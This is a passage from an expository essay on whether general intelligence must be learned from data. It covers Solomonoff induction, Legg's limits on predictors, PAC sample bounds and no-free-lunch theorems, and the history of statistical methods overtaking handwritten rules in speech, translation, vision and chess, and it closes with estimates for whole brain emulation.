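The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. To predict the next symbol, the method compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. Suppose x alternates between 0 and 1 and fits two programs. A 100-bit program alternates forever, while a 120-bit program alternates a million times and then prints only zeros. The shorter program gets about a million (2²⁰) times as much weight. The longer one still counts a little, and would outweigh the shorter one if the zeros appeared.

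The method also learns fast. Suppose a program L bits long generates the sequence. At each step, let e be the probability that the method gives to anything other than the correct next symbol. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is the product of the terms (1 − e), and this can't fall below 2⁻ᴸ, because the true program alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms shows that the e's add up to at most L · ln 2. The method only makes an error when e is at least one half, so it makes at most 2 · L · ln 2 errors. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as about 1.4 errors per bit of the program. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes fewer than 1,400 errors, even if it runs forever.

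But no computer can carry it out, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test identifies them all. A computer can approximate M(x) increasingly well from below, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is. This strongly supports premise 3 at the most general level, because the ideal way to learn from arbitrary observations can't be computed.

Even this ideal learner doesn't get everything from data. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and someone could build one with any given string wired in, which would give that string a very short program. Rathmanner and Hutter rule out such computers as unnatural, but concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one. If two computers can imitate each other with short programs, choosing one over the other changes program lengths only by a small constant.

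### Powerful predictors must be long or slow

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple method that computers can run might do almost as well. He proved that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits, where learning a sequence means making no errors after some point.

The proof takes any predictor and constructs a program that runs it on the sequence so far, then prints the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra lines, so a 10,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence that a program only slightly longer than 10,000 bits can generate. It therefore can't learn all the sequences that 20,000-bit programs can produce. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the program can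 compute which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one.

The predictor in Legg's theorem is the learner itself, before it has seen any data, and the theorem allows it unlimited data afterwards. The complexity it needs is therefore information that it can't get by observing the sequence. So the theorem doesn't show that intelligence, being complex, has to be learned. Taken alone, it counts against the hope that a short learning program with enough data could handle everything.

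Another of Legg's results removes most of that worry. A single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates at a reasonable speed, with the nth symbol arriving within 2ⁿ steps. Before predicting each symbol, the predictor runs every program up to a certain length for a limited time, and both limits grow with the sequence. The sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute. But this predictor is far too slow to use, needing more than 10⁶⁰ steps by the hundredth symbol. Legg notes that his main theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time as well as length. A powerful predictor must therefore be long or slow, so one fast enough to be practical must be long.

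Legg also found that in any consistent formal system, no particular predictor can be proved to exceed a certain level of power. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's theorem that predictors this powerful have no short description. He estimated that the limit comes at an n of around 1,000 bits, and concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental work.

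### The exchange over "MIRI's Approach"

A similar disagreement arose in 2015 about how much theory could do for AI safety. *MIRI's Approach*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommended working on problems that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. Shannon had described a perfect chess program in 1950, decades before Deep Blue. No computer could have finished its search, but programmers learned from the idea what they were approximating.

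Soares saw no comparable idea for a machine that acts in the real world. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal was to make as much diamond as possible. It could use Solomonoff's method to predict its own observations, but the predictions would come from programs it couldn't inspect. Nothing in those programs would be marked as a carbon atom, so the computer couldn't count the diamonds in a predicted future. Soares wanted to know how to build a world model that the computer could inspect and that would still represent diamond after the computer discovered quantum mechanics.

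A commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought Soares was too attached to exact solutions. He compared modern AI to computer graphics and simulation, in which everything is an approximation. The best graphics techniques start from fairly simple principles, such as dividing space into nested cubes and following rays of light through it. A full system then adds many special cases for particular kinds of scene, which engineers judge by testing because the trade-offs are too complicated for proofs. Cannell expected a good model of the world to be similar, with separate approximations for such things as fluids, solid objects and molecules, and he thought machine learning could produce most of them automatically.

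Cannell's comparison supports premise 1 in a way that Shannon's counting can't. The laws of physics may have a short description, but a program that simulated every particle would be far too slow to be useful. Each shortcut that saves time makes the program longer. A machine that has to act quickly can therefore need a long program even in a world with simple laws. Cannell generalized this from engineering practice and offered no proof.

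Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect exact solutions to most of its problems. Even AIXI, an idealized agent based on Solomonoff's method, never works out its environment exactly. He would accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling, and wrote that he would "be astonished if you avoided it". But he denied that giving up exactness meant settling for a collection of complicated tricks. He wrote that builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have made the same argument, and that they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others later worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as a network of probabilities, which replaced many improvised rules. Soares thought AI still lacked other ideas of that kind.

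Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing those systems much more widely. The networks were more complicated than the handwritten systems, but training generated that complexity, so programmers had less code to maintain.

Neither of them proposed writing the world model by hand. They disagreed about whether people could have a theory of what the learning would produce. Soares cared about this because he thought testing alone could not make a smarter-than-human machine safe. A model may predict well even if no one can check what it represents, so his concern would remain even if premise 4 were true.

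### How many examples are enough

Premise 4 is that fitting to data is efficient, and Valiant's theory makes this precise. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of |H| candidate functions, called its hypothesis class. It sees m correctly labelled examples, each drawn independently from the same source, and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) gives a short proof that this candidate is probably a good one.

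Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the cases that the source produces. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To make this chance no greater than δ, the learner needs:

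m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Ngo credits this result to Valiant, whose 1984 paper uses a related calculation about marbles. If an urn contains S kinds of marble, a sample roughly proportional to S is enough to make it very likely that the kinds missed together make up less than 1% of the urn.

Suppose the candidates are all programs of 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so ln |H| is about 693. To get at most 1% error with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and ln (1/δ) is about 4.6. The bound is then 100 × 697.7, or about 70,000 examples. For programs of a million bits, it is about 69 million. Programs a thousand times longer therefore need about a thousand times as many examples, even though the number of candidates has grown from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2^1,000,000. Reducing the risk of a bad choice from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 900 examples, but halving the permitted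 error doubles the total.

The same formula shows why learning needs compressible tasks. If H contains every Boolean function of 20 variables, the bound is about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of possible inputs. A learner could do as well by storing the correct output for each input.

Learners often need much less data than the simple bound implies. For the digit network's 763,520 bits, the bound gives more than ten million examples at 5% error, but the network learned from 50,000. The simple bound treats every setting of the weights as equally likely in advance. Goldblum and colleagues use a version that treats simpler functions as more likely, so the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has an error rate on new cases at most 19 percentage points higher than on its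 training examples. This guarantee is loose, but it applies even if the uncompressed network has more weights than there were training examples.

These guarantees have two limits that matter for general intelligence. They allow a small share of errors, which György and colleagues object to. They also assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Valiant accepted this second limit. In his illustration, one robot teaches others to recognize elephants by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots need to agree only about natural cases, and he considered what their programs do with unnatural ones irrelevant. But general intelligence includes doing well on tasks that a system wasn't built for, and the guarantees don't cover cases that the training examples didn't represent.

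### Finding a program that fits

Valiant's bound covers how much data a learner needs, but not how long it will take to find a candidate that agrees with the examples. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

Sometimes there is a much faster way. Valiant proved that a learner can find certain kinds of logical formula in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, showed that a learner can use any fast method that always finds a fitting candidate nearly as short as the shortest. There are few short candidates, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck.

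If secure ciphers exist, no fast learning method works for every function that is easy to compute. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, and a learner must predict the first bit of each encrypted message. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so any key that fits about 9,300 examples should give 99% accuracy. Yet if the cipher is secure, no feasible search can find such a key or any other good approximation. Valiant gave this as evidence that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn in practice. Someone who knows the key, however, can easily write the program by hand.

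Premise 4 therefore holds only if a feasible search exists. For neural networks, the search is gradient descent. MIRI observed in a 2015 post that researchers still had no theory of why deep networks worked so well, even as they extended what the networks could do. The evidence that gradient descent was a feasible search came from experiments.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine premise 4 completely. David Wolpert published the best known of them in 1996. He proved that, for problems with two possible answers, every learning method has an average accuracy of 50% on examples it hasn't seen, if the average covers all possible problems equally.

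For example, three binary inputs have eight possible combinations. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for seven of them. Exactly two functions fit all seven answers, and they disagree on the eighth, so any prediction the learner makes is right for one function and wrong for the other.

The theorem is correct, but it averages over the same functions that Shannon counted, and nearly all of those are effectively random. No method can predict the missing entries of a random table. A handwritten program also averages 50%, since it is equivalent to a learner that ignores its data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer explicit programs to learned ones.

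In a second version, every learner has some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. People have used such results to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method. Goldblum and colleagues argue instead that real problems tend to be simple and that neural networks tend towards simple answers. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and advertisement clicks as images, then trained networks designed for vision on them. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove meaningful limits on their errors. Language models, even untrained ones with random weights, also gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate.

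This answers the objection to statistical learning based on the theorem, but it also shows that learning from data always depends on assumptions. People chose the network's design, and its bias toward simple functions existed before training. The network can learn from the data only because that bias happens to suit the world.

### Other ways to get information

If premises 1 to 3 are true of most of what an intelligent machine has to do, the machine needs more information about the world than people can type in. But it doesn't follow that the machine has to get that information through statistical fitting.

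Instruction can be far more efficient than learning from examples. A teacher who knows a 1,000-bit program can send it in 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence, whereas Valiant's bound requires 70,000 examples. Valiant had to exclude this possibility from his model, because a teacher who could choose the order of the examples could use one example to mean 0 and another to mean 1, and spell out the program. He expected explicit programming to become essential for skills beyond a certain difficulty. A good teacher would break these skills down into simpler concepts, name the concepts and put them in order, much as a programmer does.

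A machine can also learn by asking questions instead of relying on random examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale of a million values at which the right answer changes from no to yes. By asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, it can find the exact point in 20 questions. Valiant's bound for random examples is about 1,800, and it guarantees only 99% accuracy. Valiant also proved that a learner can recover a logical formula exactly from questions alone if each variable appears only once in the formula. The number of questions grows as the cube of the number of variables. However, the learner needs someone who can answer unusually informative questions, and Valiant didn't claim that such a person would be available.

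Evolution supplied much of what people start with. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold about six billion bits, enough for many million-bit programs. But Cannell noted in the 2015 exchange that DNA has no room for a full set of adult values, which an infant's brain couldn't use anyway. Children have to get those values from experience, including what other people tell them. Copying a brain would transfer both its inherited structure and whatever it had learned.

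A defender of the argument can reply that these routes mostly pass on information that something else learned earlier. Teachers learned from experience, and so did any brain we might copy. Evolution might count as statistical learning too, because it keeps the variants that did well in past environments, and these often do well in new ones. This reply makes statistical learning look necessary at the origin of intelligence, but it stretches the term to cover almost any process that picks up information through trial and error. It also gives engineers little guidance on how to build a machine, and it leaves out knowledge that people get by deduction or by asking exact questions.

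A narrower, practical claim still holds. A feasible amount of data is enough for a learner when nobody can state the function, examples of it are plentiful, a few errors are acceptable and future cases will resemble past ones. Reading handwriting meets all these conditions, and so does much of perception and language. Multiplication doesn't, because people can state the method and want every answer to be right. A general intelligence has to handle both kinds of task. Even for the first kind, the theory only guarantees that the data are sufficient, and researchers had to test whether a computer could find a function that fits them.

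## How statistical methods displaced handwritten rules, 1970s to 2023

Speech recognition, translation, image recognition and chess are useful tests of the theory because researchers tried both handwritten and statistical methods on each. Statistical methods won in all four, but by widely varying margins, and the winning systems still contained a good deal of handwritten code.

### Speech and translation

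In the 1970s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a competition between speech recognition programs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton writes in his essay on the history of AI, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that methods based on human knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, such as the successive parts of a word, and give a probability to each step along the chain and to each sound a state can produce.

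Sutton's summary slightly oversimplifies the history. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon University program that met the agency's targets in 1976, turned a handwritten grammar and handwritten pronunciations into a network of about 15,000 states, much like a Markov model, and searched for the path that best matched the sound. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM went further and estimated its probabilities from recordings and text. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes Jelinek's joke that his speech recognizer got better every time he fired a linguist.

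The IBM group then applied the same idea to translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, pretend that a French sentence F began as an English sentence E, which passed through a noisy channel and came out as French. Translating F means finding the English sentence that most probably went in. By Bayes' theorem:

Pr(E | F) = Pr(E) · Pr(F | E) / Pr(F)

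Pr(F) is the same for every candidate, so the program looks for the E that makes Pr(E) · Pr(F | E) largest. A language model estimates Pr(E), which is how likely E is as a piece of English, and a channel model estimates Pr(F | E), which is how likely E is to turn into F.

Suppose the French is *le grand match*. IBM's program learned that "the" produces *le* with probability 0.610. The other numbers below are invented, and this simplified channel model ignores word order.

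| Candidate | Language model (per million) | Channel model | Product (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the big game | 8 | 0.610 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0366 | 0.293 |
| the large game | 0.2 | 0.610 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0488 | 0.0098 |
| game big the | 0.0001 | 0.610 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0366 | 0.0000037 |

The channel model gives "large" a slightly higher probability, but English speakers rarely say "the large game", so "the big game" ends up 30 times as probable. Each model supplies information the other lacks. To test a language model alone, Brown and colleagues jumbled the words of 38 short English sentences and had the program pick the most probable order. Using only the probability of each word given the two before it, the program restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight.

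The channel probabilities came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both English and French. The group extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences, but nobody had marked which word translated which. The program begins by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It uses these probabilities to estimate how the words in each pair line up, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. For example, the program might start with two pairs, *la maison* with "the house" and *la fleur* with "the flower". At first "the" is equally likely to produce *la*, *maison* or *fleur*. Because *la* occurs alongside "the" in both pairs, its probability rises from one third to 0.5 after one round and 0.6 after two.

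In one experiment, the group estimated about 81 million numbers this way from only 40,000 pairs of sentences. The most probable translation of "hear" was *bravo*, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" Someone writing a dictionary for the program could have added this translation only if they had thought of it.

In a second experiment, with a small vocabulary, only 35 of 73 translations were acceptable. The agency's 1993 tests compared Candide, the group's later system, with Systran, a commercial program whose developers had been writing dictionaries and rules since the 1960s. After five years of work on statistical translation, the group had roughly matched Systran. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored higher for fluency (0.580 to 0.540) but lower for preserving the meaning (0.670 to 0.743).

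By 2011, statistical methods had largely displaced handwritten rules in speech recognition and machine translation. Peter Norvig reported in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that every major speech recognizer and every top entrant in translation competitions was trained on data. Machine translation covered about 4,000 language pairs, and a statistical system was by far the best for all of them except Japanese to English, where a hybrid of statistics and handwritten rules performed about as well.

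In their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Norvig and his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira argued that statistical methods succeeded in speech recognition and translation because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes, which produces huge numbers of examples for free, and not because these tasks are easier than other language tasks. They also argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

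### Vision

Vision researchers spent years designing features, measurements that summarize an image for a classifier. One popular kind, David Lowe's SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the patch around each with 128 numbers that measure how sharply the brightness changes in different directions.

The 2012 ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Programs made five guesses about each new photograph and erred only if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million weights, which worked directly from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival, which used SIFT and other handmade features.

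That rival also learned from the photographs, using a statistical method to match features its designers had made by hand to categories. The competition therefore compared a system that learned almost everything with one that learned only the last stage. No entry used handwritten rules to recognize categories such as leopards.

The Toronto network also had some human knowledge built in. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Its designers assumed that an edge or a patch of colour looks much the same wherever it appears. Each filter in the first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels and applies to some 3,000 positions, so learning a separate filter for each position would require some 3,000 times as many weights in that layer.

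### Chess

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because developers could replace a handwritten component with a trained one without changing the rest of the program. The two main parts of a chess engine are the search, which tries sequences of moves, and the evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches.

The usual search method, alpha-beta, saves time by ignoring moves that can't affect the result. Suppose an engine playing White has found a move that leaves it at least 0.3 of a pawn ahead, whatever Black replies. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that leaves White a pawn behind. It can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies. A programmer can prove that this always gives the same result as examining everything to the same depth.

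When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its largely handwritten evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or the safety of a king. Grandmasters advised the team on how much each feature should count, and the team adjusted some of the values using games between strong players.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the company described in full in 2018, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For each position, the network estimated who would win and which moves were promising. A search used those estimates to choose moves, which were usually better than the network's own picks. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network's estimates came closer to the search's choices and the results of the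 games. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a leading engine with a handwritten evaluation. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, with a draw counting as half. AlphaZero scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. Its learned evaluation had made up for a thousandfold disadvantage in search speed, but the handwritten program was only slightly weaker.

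Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, added a neural network trained to evaluate positions in August 2020. The developers adapted it from engines for shogi (Japanese chess). The network was small enough to run on an ordinary processor, whereas AlphaZero's large network ran on specialized chips. Most of its inputs stay the same from one move to the next, so the engine updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. Even so, Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the engine examined only half as many positions per second with the network as without it.

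Stockfish became much stronger when it used a neural network to evaluate positions. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast test games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points. Another 40,000 games, with more time and more processors, showed a gain of 89. The search was still explicit alpha-beta code, so the improvement came from how the engine scored positions.

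The two evaluations had overlapping origins. Stockfish's experts wrote the old evaluation but tuned its numbers by running thousands of test games, so it was partly fitted to data. The network learned from scores for millions of positions, produced by moderately deep searches that originally used the handwritten evaluation. It could outperform that evaluation because it learned to predict the score the evaluation would give after a search several moves ahead, much as Samuel's checkers program had in the 1950s.

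For the next three years Stockfish used both. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project, the engine used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster handwritten evaluation when one side was well ahead. This gained another 20 points. As the networks improved, the old code mattered less. The developers' notes in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) describe three tests of 100,000 games each, in which removing the handwritten evaluation weakened the engine by 1.7 to 2.4 points. The developers deleted it that summer, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points below the network by then, so an engine using it alone would have scored about 19% against one using the network.

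In 2026 Stockfish still combines a trained evaluation with an explicit search. Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. Its successor, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 points stronger and consistently wins engine championships. People still choose its network's inputs, and for this version they removed some about threats and added others about pairs of pawns. The training data consist of hundreds of billions of positions with scores from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela has a much larger network and searches far fewer positions, and it lost the final of most of the major tournaments that Stockfish won before version 16. At the top of computer chess, fast handwritten search has therefore helped more than the more accurate evaluation of a bigger network.

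### Prediction and understanding

At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that statistical work on language "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". A model might predict what people say without explaining why language works as it does. Chomsky had been making related arguments since the 1950s, including one about sentences such as "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment". The verb has to agree with "she" however many times the speaker says "ever", so a model that looks back only a fixed number of words will eventually get the agreement wrong.

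Norvig accepts that argument, but it applies to models like IBM's, which looked back one or two words, and not to statistical models in general. A grammar with probabilities attached to its rules can keep track of the subject over any distance. Chomsky had also doubted that a child could learn a billion parameters in the hundred million seconds of childhood. Norvig replied that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, and that a learner can set most of them close to zero at once. IBM's translation experiment had already done something similar, fitting 81 million parameters to about 800,000 words in each language.

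Norvig thinks that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" that a model has got something right about language. He compares the spelling rule "I before E except after C" with counts from a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time. Adding the exception lowers this to 75.3%, because words like "science" and "society" are common. Norvig concedes that a large table of letter sequences would be far more accurate but still wouldn't explain how English spelling works. An explanation would need a model of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from, but he argues that such a model could also be trained.

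Norvig's career is also some evidence for statistical methods. He spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he changed his mind, and he saw colleagues make the same switch but none go the other way. None of this refutes Chomsky's claim about what science should aim for, but even if that claim is correct, it gives an engineer no reason to expect a handwritten translator to work better than a trained one.

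### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay draws a broader conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. Building in what researchers know about a task helps at first and satisfies them, but it later holds them back, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. Sutton calls this lesson bitter because the approach that researchers prefer is defeated.

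Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, though people often take it to be about learning alone. One of his main examples is Deep Blue, in which he notes that learning didn't play a big role, so part of his evidence is the success of an explicit program. The lesson is about how a method's performance changes as computers get faster, whether or not the method fits a model to data.

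Deep Blue is also an awkward example for Sutton, because its designers built in a lot of chess knowledge as well as a fast search. Handwritten chess programs kept improving after it beat Kasparov. Stockfish 14, from 2021, was at least 400 rating points stronger than Stockfish 7, from 2016, and Stockfish used a neural network for only the last year of that period. Volunteers were still improving its handwritten code when the network, which evaluated positions better, was added.

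The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, now in the design of networks and the preparation of training data. People design convolutional networks so that they don't have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. People also collect and label the training images, which Brooks considered "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the knowledge directly. In his example, a network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and people can recognize red in any light. Brooks wanted researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including human design, data, computing and electricity.

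He is right that learned systems need human design, and engineers still choose Stockfish's inputs. But labelling a photograph isn't "just as much" work as explaining how to recognize what is in it. A person can label a thousand stop signs without being able to say how they recognize red at dusk, so labels can supply the unstated knowledge that the builders of expert systems struggled to get.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

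Sutton is less sure than many AI researchers that large language models, which train on vast amounts of text, are the best example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use enormous computing power but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another case of researchers relying too heavily on human knowledge. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports his proposal for an agent that contains no knowledge specific to the world and sets itself problems as it goes along. He thinks its core might be about five pages of code, but admits that researchers don't yet have the reliable continual learning methods it would need.

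Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that researchers attached to human knowledge have tended to dismiss learning. His critics think language models show how the two can work together. Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned from human games first and was still superhuman at Go, although AlphaZero was better without them. He also argues that nobody could have trained a model from scratch to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by rewarding correct answers, because the model first had to learn enough from human text to get some answers right.

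Others object that Sutton underestimates the resources needed to learn from scratch. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, compares it to running evolution again. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, makes the related point that animals are born with a great deal inherited from evolution. On this view, training on text is a crude substitute for that inheritance.

Rogers agrees with Sutton that language models depend on human knowledge, but doubts that they could ever stop depending on it. A chess program can generate any number of games and use the rules to determine who won. A language model has to get facts about the world and the ways people talk from people, and both keep changing. Rogers therefore thinks that games were a misleading guide to language, and that scaling up language models has made them more dependent on human work. This seems right for knowledge of what people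 say and do, but it is less convincing for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check an answer without human help.

In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus treats Sutton's doubts about large language models as support for his own long-standing criticism of them. But Sutton's alternative contains even less handwritten knowledge. Sutton and his critics disagree about whether a machine should learn from human text or from its own experience, and none of them wants to go back to typing in facts as Cyc's staff did.

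### From winning to being necessary

These contests compared what particular teams could build with the labour, data and computers they had at the time. A handwritten system's loss showed that it was more expensive or slower to improve, but didn't rule out the existence of an adequate handwritten program.

Programs with handwritten evaluation can play superhuman chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion without learning much from data, and Stockfish was far stronger than any human before it used a neural network. The network added about 90 Elo points, enough to decide tournaments between engines, but Stockfish didn't need them to beat people. The evidence that learning is necessary is stronger in speech, translation and vision, where decades of handwritten work never produced a system that matched people. Even that evidence supports only the claim that human programmers needed learning in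 practice, and doesn't settle whether a handwritten system could match people in principle.

These four fields also weren't a random sample of what an intelligent machine has to do. In each, examples were plentiful or a program could generate them, and some mistakes were acceptable. Valiant's theory already favoured learning under those conditions, so the results provide little evidence about tasks with few examples or no room for error.

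The lesson also depends on computing power having become much cheaper over the period Sutton describes, while experts' time did not. Patel asked him whether careful handwritten solutions might make sense again if AI systems could do the researchers' work, so that the supply of expert labour grew as fast as computing power. Sutton doubted it, because AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by dropping outside expertise and learning from experience. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history and said it need not hold for the next 70.

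## Brain simulation as an alternative route, 2008 to 2026

Instead of writing knowledge into a program or training a model on data, engineers could try to copy it from a human brain. Human brains are generally intelligent and work by physical processes, so a computer model that reproduced those processes faithfully enough should be generally intelligent too. Engineers would not have to train the model or understand how intelligence works.

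*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes in detail a plan to scan a particular brain, build a software model of it and run the model. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organized as it is. This would avoid the problem that defeated Cyc, because no one would have to put their common sense into words. The scan would copy everything the person knows along with the rest of their brain.

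Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing brain models on ten dimensions of realism, and no model did well on all of them.

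### How much detail is enough?

The argument assumes that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour. It also assumes that below some level the details stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so a program that emulates an old computer can work with the machine's stored bits and ignore the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, which makes the atmosphere harder to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains also lack scale separation, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

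"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) says the brain is probably chaotic, so a simulated copy would soon drift away from the original. It still counts the copy as a success if the copy does something the original might have done, given the random noise in the brain.

The table gives some of their estimates for a human brain. The range of years reflects different assumptions about how fast computing gets cheaper.

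| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | When $1 million buys enough speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
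| Metabolism | The same, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants guessed that brain emulation would require a level of detail somewhere from spiking neural networks to metabolism. Simulating metabolism would take ten million times more computing power than simulating spiking networks, and nobody has narrowed the range much since. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the required level of detail is still unknown.

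Computers are now fast enough to meet the lower end of the 2008 estimates for simulating a human brain. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the estimate for a spiking network, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8,000 required. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one modern graphics chip could run a fairly simple model of a worm's or a fly's brain, and a small cluster could run a mouse's. A model of a human brain would need a cluster about as large as the biggest that AI companies have built. Moving data between chips could still make such a model slow, because memory and the connections between chips have improved much less than processors.

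Copying a brain may also be an inefficient way to get its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a much lower estimate, based on comparing narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. By that estimate, a machine performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second already exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. If so, even a spiking copy would use about a thousand times more computing than the brain's functions require.

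### From a wiring map to a running model

To make a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains the next steps in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

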